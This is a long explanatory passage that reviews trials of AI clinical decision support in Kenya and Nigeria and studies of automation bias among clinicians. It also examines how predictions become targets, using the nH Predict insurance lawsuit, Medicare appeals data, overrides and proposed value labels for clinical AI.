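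The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This casts doubt on the total number of errors, but it doesn't undermine the finding that AI Consult helped, because random disagreement tends to hide a difference between two groups. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

The software also did little until managers promoted it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed each one how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The later results therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

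### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of AI Consult in the same network. The trial began in April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and the results came out in 2026. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the program and 51 of whom did not.

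Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family doctors reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. They still had to use their judgement, but they were judging events that had happened to patients, so a wrong prescription that did no noticeable harm would probably never have reached them.

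The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and, like the earlier reviewers, preferred those written with AI. These notes had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the group without AI (94 of 4,654). Officers with AI also diagnosed no more cases of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition, two conditions the researchers had chosen to check.

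After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08). Without adjustment, the odds of failure were instead about 8% higher with AI (odds ratio about 1.08).

The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while Zimmerman had 401 without and 1,088 with. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

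| Clinic (invented figures) | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most of the AI group's patients go to clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Similarly, one busy officer with many failures can shift a group's raw total.

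The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it is too uncertain to establish a benefit. Estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, because the method used to calculate them pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

### What the trial could have missed

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. By a similar calculation, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take four to five times as many patients. Serious events were even rarer. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other were hospitalized or died, and detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. The reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the software, but a trial of this size can't rule out rare harm.

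A modest benefit could still be worthwhile. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, preventing each failure would cost about $8, excluding staff time and the records system. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient.

The trial may have understated what the software can do. Many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier study, in which clinicians learned to avoid some mistakes before the program pointed them out. Officers also fully followed the advice in only 20% of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, and partly followed it in another 57%, although the panel rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, which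 is several generations old.

### Doctors who met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who had examined the patients with judges who had only read about them, across 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Neither version affected the patient's care. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without knowing which was which.

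Because of an error in the records system, the doctors at first always saw the original plan before the revised one. The researchers used only the ratings from 491 later visits, when the order was random. The health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of all patients, but the doctors saw almost no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines and instructions, but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

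Three more highly trained academic doctors then read the notes for 59 of the patients. The researchers picked cases where the clinic's doctor had rated the original plan especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so error rates were bound to be high. The table shows how the two sets of judges rated the same plans.

| | Academics who read the notes | Doctors who examined the patients |
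|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Original plans that risked long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Revised plans that risked long-term harm | 12% | 41% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academics saw a clear improvement, but the changes the clinic's doctors saw could all be due to chance. With so few patients, chance may also explain part of the difference between the two groups' judgments.

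Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the clinic's doctors did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's doctors may have known something that wasn't recorded, such as that a patient had come about another problem and was unlikely to take daily pills. The two groups may also have used different time horizons, which would matter because treating blood pressure does little for a patient this week but may prevent a stroke years later.

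### What the laboratory found

Abaluck and colleagues also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The results gave the researchers a check independent of both groups of doctors.

After the model's feedback, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. This was a useful saving, since only 2.6% of patients had malaria. The other test would have been positive, and the health worker dropped it by mistake after the model advised confirming the result before treatment. Health workers also added 15 tests for urinary infection and 27 for anaemia, and each set found one case. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had it, so 27 tests given at random would have found about three cases. These results give no sign that the model chose patients for testing better than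 chance, though the numbers are too small to show that it did worse. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

The clinic's doctors did not order tests for most of the anaemia cases either, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of good care. Adding cheap tests that a doctor would not have ordered could sometimes improve care, even if the doctor rates it as an error.

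The health workers were also supposed to filter out bad advice. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they barely distinguished between the two. They did better with general advice to patients, following 34% of the suggestions that matched the doctor's plan and 11% of those that didn't. Another language model, GPT-5, sorted the suggestions, so these figures are approximate.

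Poor notes explain only a little of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

### When clinicians trust wrong advice

More training does not necessarily make people better at spotting bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

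| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "less sensitive" patients | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
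| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

A hospital that checked the false labels in the first experiment by comparing recovery rates would conclude that they were accurate. The labels led physicians to give the drug to fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, so we would expect only 48% of those patients to recover, compared with 65% of the others. To find the error, the hospital would have to compare only patients who got the drug, 70% of whom recover whatever their label.

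The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, so trusting the labels at first was reasonable. The experiments also do not show that the physicians erred because the labels came from AI, since no group got the same labels from another source. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to AI. The physicians were also volunteers from an online survey site who reported their own profession.

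*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a computer's suggestions too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested classifications, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, though this group had only five members (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). The comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

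In a 2026 study, ten readers assessed the same mammograms with and without a commercial AI product, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' typical detection rate fell from 71% on their own to 39% with AI. Where the software had raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared more of the mammograms with AI (39%) than without it (21%). They seem to have questioned the software's marks more than the absence of a mark. The test set contained an unusually high share of AI mistakes, so the study can't show whether the product would do more good than harm in a clinic.

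To measure over-reliance on AI, researchers need to know how often doctors would make the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the software ran in the background even when doctors couldn't see it. When its diagnosis was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see the software and 19 of 47 (40%) where they couldn't. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the software's influence than the 57%, though it could be due to chance.

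Official approval doesn't guarantee that software will make doctors more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union. Eighty-two physicians each tried to diagnose three written cases of rheumatic disease. Those using the software were right 33% of the time and took 94 seconds per case, while those using their usual resources were right 35% of the time and took 206 seconds. Using the software raised the first group's average confidence from 39% to 57%, well above their accuracy. The software alone also scored 33%, so copying its answers could hardly have improved their accuracy. The trial used only three cases, all of unusual diseases, so the accuracy figures could be very different on another set.

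Relying on AI can still improve care if the AI is accurate enough. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time. With AI, they are right 95% of the time when its advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctors will be right in 89.5% of cases. If it is right only 70% of the time, they will be right in 78.5%, which is worse than without it. The break-even point is about 73%. Even above that point, the patients whose doctors get wrong advice are worse off than they would have been without the software. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, notes that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice.

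### How to read a study of AI-assisted care

A hospital considering such software can ask four questions about each study.

- *What was the outcome?* Ratings can rise because clinicians write more, while test results, hospital admissions and deaths are harder to improve on paper. If the outcome combines several events, look at how many of each there were.
- *Who was the judge?* Users are a poor choice. The Nigerian health workers said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. AI judges need checking too. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the Kenyan records, the models found 22% and 19% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. They may favour notes shaped by advice from another OpenAI model.
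- *What could the judge see?* A judge who reads only the record can't notice what the clinician failed to ask. The record may also contain the software's own words, since AI Consult let officers in the Kenyan trial copy its suggestions into their notes.
- *How long was the follow-up, and who dropped out?* Two weeks may be long enough to detect a badly treated chest infection, but not the effects of untreated high blood pressure. Small losses matter when the outcome is rare. The Kenyan trial lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. That is less than 1% of everyone enrolled, but the two groups differed by only eight treatment failures.

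## Keeping the objective open to correction in use

Software can pass every test before launch and still go wrong later, because people change how they work once a number affects them. For example, a forecast of how long patients will stay in a nursing facility is harmless by itself, but it becomes an objective if managers judge staff by how closely stays match it, even though nobody designed it as one.

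Suppose ten similar patients need 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 25 and 34 days of care. The average is 17, so the software predicts 17 days for each of them. If the insurer stops paying after day 17 and everyone leaves by then, the three patients who need the most care lose 28 days of care in total.

| Invented example | Patients stay as long as they need | Payment stops at the prediction |
|---|---|---|
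| Average stay | 17 days | 14.2 days |
| Average gap between prediction and stay | 5.6 days | 2.8 days |

The predictions now look twice as accurate, though the software is the same. If developers retrain it on the new records, it will predict 14.2 days for the next ten patients, and stopping payment there would cut the average stay to 13 days. Each round of cuts makes patients appear to need less care in the records. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

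### What nH Predict estimates

A dispute over this kind of target has reached the American courts. It concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth uses the tool in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to cover older Americans, so an insurer keeps more money if its members use less care. Patients go to skilled nursing facilities for daily nursing or rehabilitation, often after leaving hospital. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in one of these facilities in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

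UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what the tool estimates, including the length of a patient's stay, how much her abilities will improve, how much help she will need at home and her risk of returning to hospital. The estimates draw on the records of similar patients. The length of those patients' stays is only a proxy for need, because it also depended on what insurers were willing to pay for.

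In 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), which is critical of the insurer, says staff who missed the target risked discipline. STAT's reporters relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, according to Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. No court has yet ruled on whether the reports are accurate.

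One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so nobody could meet such a target patient by patient. If the target applied to the average, a coordinator with ten such patients would have 1.7 days to spare. One patient who needed ten extra days would use those up, and the other nine would have to leave 8.3 days early between them.

UnitedHealth Group says that only physicians deny care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve more days but can't refuse them. They use the tool to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose when to check whether she still qualifies for cover.

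It is hard to tell from the timing of a denial which account is right. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient whose projected stay was 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. But a denial could also fall on that day if the projection only set the review date and a physician then decided independently. The patient entered the facility in June 2019, a month before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the case may involve another of naviHealth's clients.

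A better test would compare patients in similar condition whom physicians reviewed on the same day of their stay. If the physicians ignored the predictions, they should have denied care equally often whether the software had predicted 15 days or 25.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to Potter, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estate sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict in place of doctors.

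In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on the insurer's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court could therefore determine who made the decisions without determining whether the patients needed more care. One of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the amount members overpaid for their insurance, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

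The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's design goals and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, and documents from its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. For a dispute about staff targets, the personnel records are probably more useful than the code. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

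UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that the insurer did not cover Lokken's later care but denies the central allegations. It states that the court has not certified the case as a class action; certification would let the plaintiffs represent other members. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), their motion for certification is due by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Potter reports that Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

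### Appeals and the "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients challenged were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Official data give a better picture of appeals in general. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. A companion HHS OIG report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two other kinds of facility.

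| Decisions | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Denials linked to nH Predict, as the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval, 2023 | 12% | over 80% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| The same, where naviHealth made the decision | not given | 97% |
| Admission to inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | not given | 43% |
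| Admission to a long-term acute care hospital, June 2024 | not given | 36% |

The inspector general's figures cover patients seeking admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays that had already begun. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. The 97% therefore can't be used to measure the tool's errors.

Even for the decisions they cover, these figures leave the error rate very uncertain. Of 1,000 denials of admission to a nursing facility, patients or their doctors would appeal 180 and win 171. If every denial had been appealed, insurers would have reversed between 17% and 99% of them, depending on how many of the other 820 appeals would have succeeded. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but so may people with persistent relatives or a well-staffed hospital. Some appeals also succeed because the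 doctor sends better paperwork the second time.

An independent doctor could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If 40 out of 200 were wrong, the true share would probably be between 15% and 26%.

Appeals correct many individual mistakes, but a patient has to know that she can appeal, and she has to do it while she is ill. Under Medicare's rules, she gets a notice that her coverage is ending, but she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. Winning may not settle the matter, since the insurer can issue another notice later. In 2026 two senators asked three large insurers how often this happened, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

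An insurer can also learn to predict who will appeal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning for this in December 2022. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier and avoid reversals, which would help patients. But an insurer could also use the predictions to deny care to patients who are unlikely to appeal. The emails about the discussion do not show that UnitedHealthcare did this. A regulator could check for it by comparing how often independent reviewers find mistakes in denials with a high predicted chance of appeal and in denials with a low one.

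### Overrides and exceptions

An override is a quicker safeguard than an appeal, because the clinician can correct the decision before the patient loses anything. naviHealth's rules favour the patient on paper, since a coordinator can extend a stay alone but only a physician can refuse it. A length-of-stay target would discourage extensions, because each one would count against the coordinator who approved it. An organisation can check whether staff who often extend stays get worse appraisals.

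Time pressure can discourage overrides too. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee discussed a tool that points reviewers to evidence in a patient's file. When members asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. They were also told that the tool saved six to ten minutes per review. Because doctors can readily accept wrong advice from software, someone should check how much of that time was saved by reading less of the file.

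The committee also learned that another model had increased denials in early tests. According to the minutes, this was because of contrary evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may have been an improvement, but the company would need to test whether reviewers using the model were equally good at finding evidence in the patient's favour.

The reasons staff record for their decisions can show what software leaves out, if staff write them for that purpose. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Humana changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions, and a lead medical director said the additions would help the company "uphold a denial on appeal". An explanation written to hold up on appeal may leave out the reviewer's doubts. It would help to keep a separate record of where staff thought the software was wrong, and to bar managers from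 using it in appraisals or appeals.

An *exception* is a standing rule for patients whom the usual calculation doesn't suit. A man with a predicted stay of 17 days might need 25 because he lives alone up three flights of stairs. With an exception for unsafe homes, his nurse wouldn't have to argue that the prediction was wrong. There is less evidence for exceptions than for appeals, and exceptions may mostly help patients whose doctors know about them. Publishing how many exceptions each hospital requests would show whether some hospitals never request any.

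### Reviewing the goal and watching other outcomes

Overrides and appeals deal with one patient at a time, so somebody also has to review the objective itself on a fixed date. Such a review can fail if it judges the objective by the objective's own measure of success. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that by March 2022 the insurer CVS had shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS had also tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", which approved too many cases that the company thought should be denied and called "Mistake" approvals. A fair review would count mistaken denials in the same way and include patients and independent clinicians. It would also need the power to change the goal. The UK liver review proposed such a change when it recommended replacing benefit with need.

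The review needs data on outcomes that the system doesn't optimise. For nursing-facility stays, these include falls, returns to hospital, whether patients can wash and dress themselves, and what families pay. UnitedHealth already has part of this from nH Predict, which estimates how much patients' abilities will improve. If stays last as long as predicted but patients go home less able than predicted, the stays may be too short.

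Averages can hide a problem even when the data exist. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all advance-approval requests barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. But its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, and its rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company was introducing automation and handing decisions to naviHealth at the time, so the figures can't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to software.

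Results for separate groups also matter. In June 2024, insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. The administrators did not explicitly agree to OIG's recommendations, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

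### Labels for values

Patients and clinicians can't object to a goal they don't know about. In January 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* published a proposal for labels that would disclose the values in clinical AI. Isaac Kohane, who runs the Human Values Project, led the paper, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*.

The paper describes a hypothetical 60-year-old man with back pain. Software set up for a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, while software tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, but the man would probably want to know who had chosen the software's priorities.

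A "Values In the Model" label would have two parts. In the first, developers would state any viewpoint they had built in, for example that they had trained the system to recommend more treatment. The second would report the results of testing the system on a library of cases in which values conflict, and comparing its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others. The label might show that a system's choices usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients. It could also show whether the system tends to recommend aggressive treatment, or puts preventing harm above respecting a patient's wishes.

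A hospital could use such a label when choosing between products. It would be less useful to a patient whose insurer has already chosen. Test cases can also leak into the training data for later models, so the library would need regular updates. Since developers benefit from a flattering label, someone independent should run the tests.

The proposal does not show that labels would change decisions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same recommendations for patients who want different things, and showing the label to only one group. If the label works, the doctors who see it should reject the advice more often than the other group when it conflicts with what the patient wants, but not when it doesn't.

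A label for nH Predict would have to cover how an organisation uses its predictions, including any staff targets or bonuses that depend on them. Managers can set a 1% target without changing the software, so a family would not learn about it from a label that accurately described only how the software estimates length of stay from similar patients.

### What developers have to disclose

American rules cover part of this. Since January 2025, makers of certified patient-record software have had to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, its intended patients and users, what it predicts, who paid for its development and how well it performed in tests. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check the current rule before relying on it.

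The FDA regulates some decision software as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Nonbinding FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends explaining the software's purpose, inputs and logic in plain language. An insurer's tool for managing coverage would probably fall outside both sets of rules.

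In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told Medicare Advantage insurers that software may help predict a patient's length of stay, but that the prediction alone can't justify ending the patient's care. To enforce this, the administrators need to know how staff reached each decision.

European Union medical device law already requires manufacturers to state a product's intended purpose, users and performance. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, the AI Act also requires developers to record what they designed the system to optimise. That record is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, while hospitals get instructions covering purpose, accuracy, risks and human oversight.

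These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. Neither the American nor the European disclosure rules require an organisation to tell patients that it judges staff by how closely they follow a prediction.
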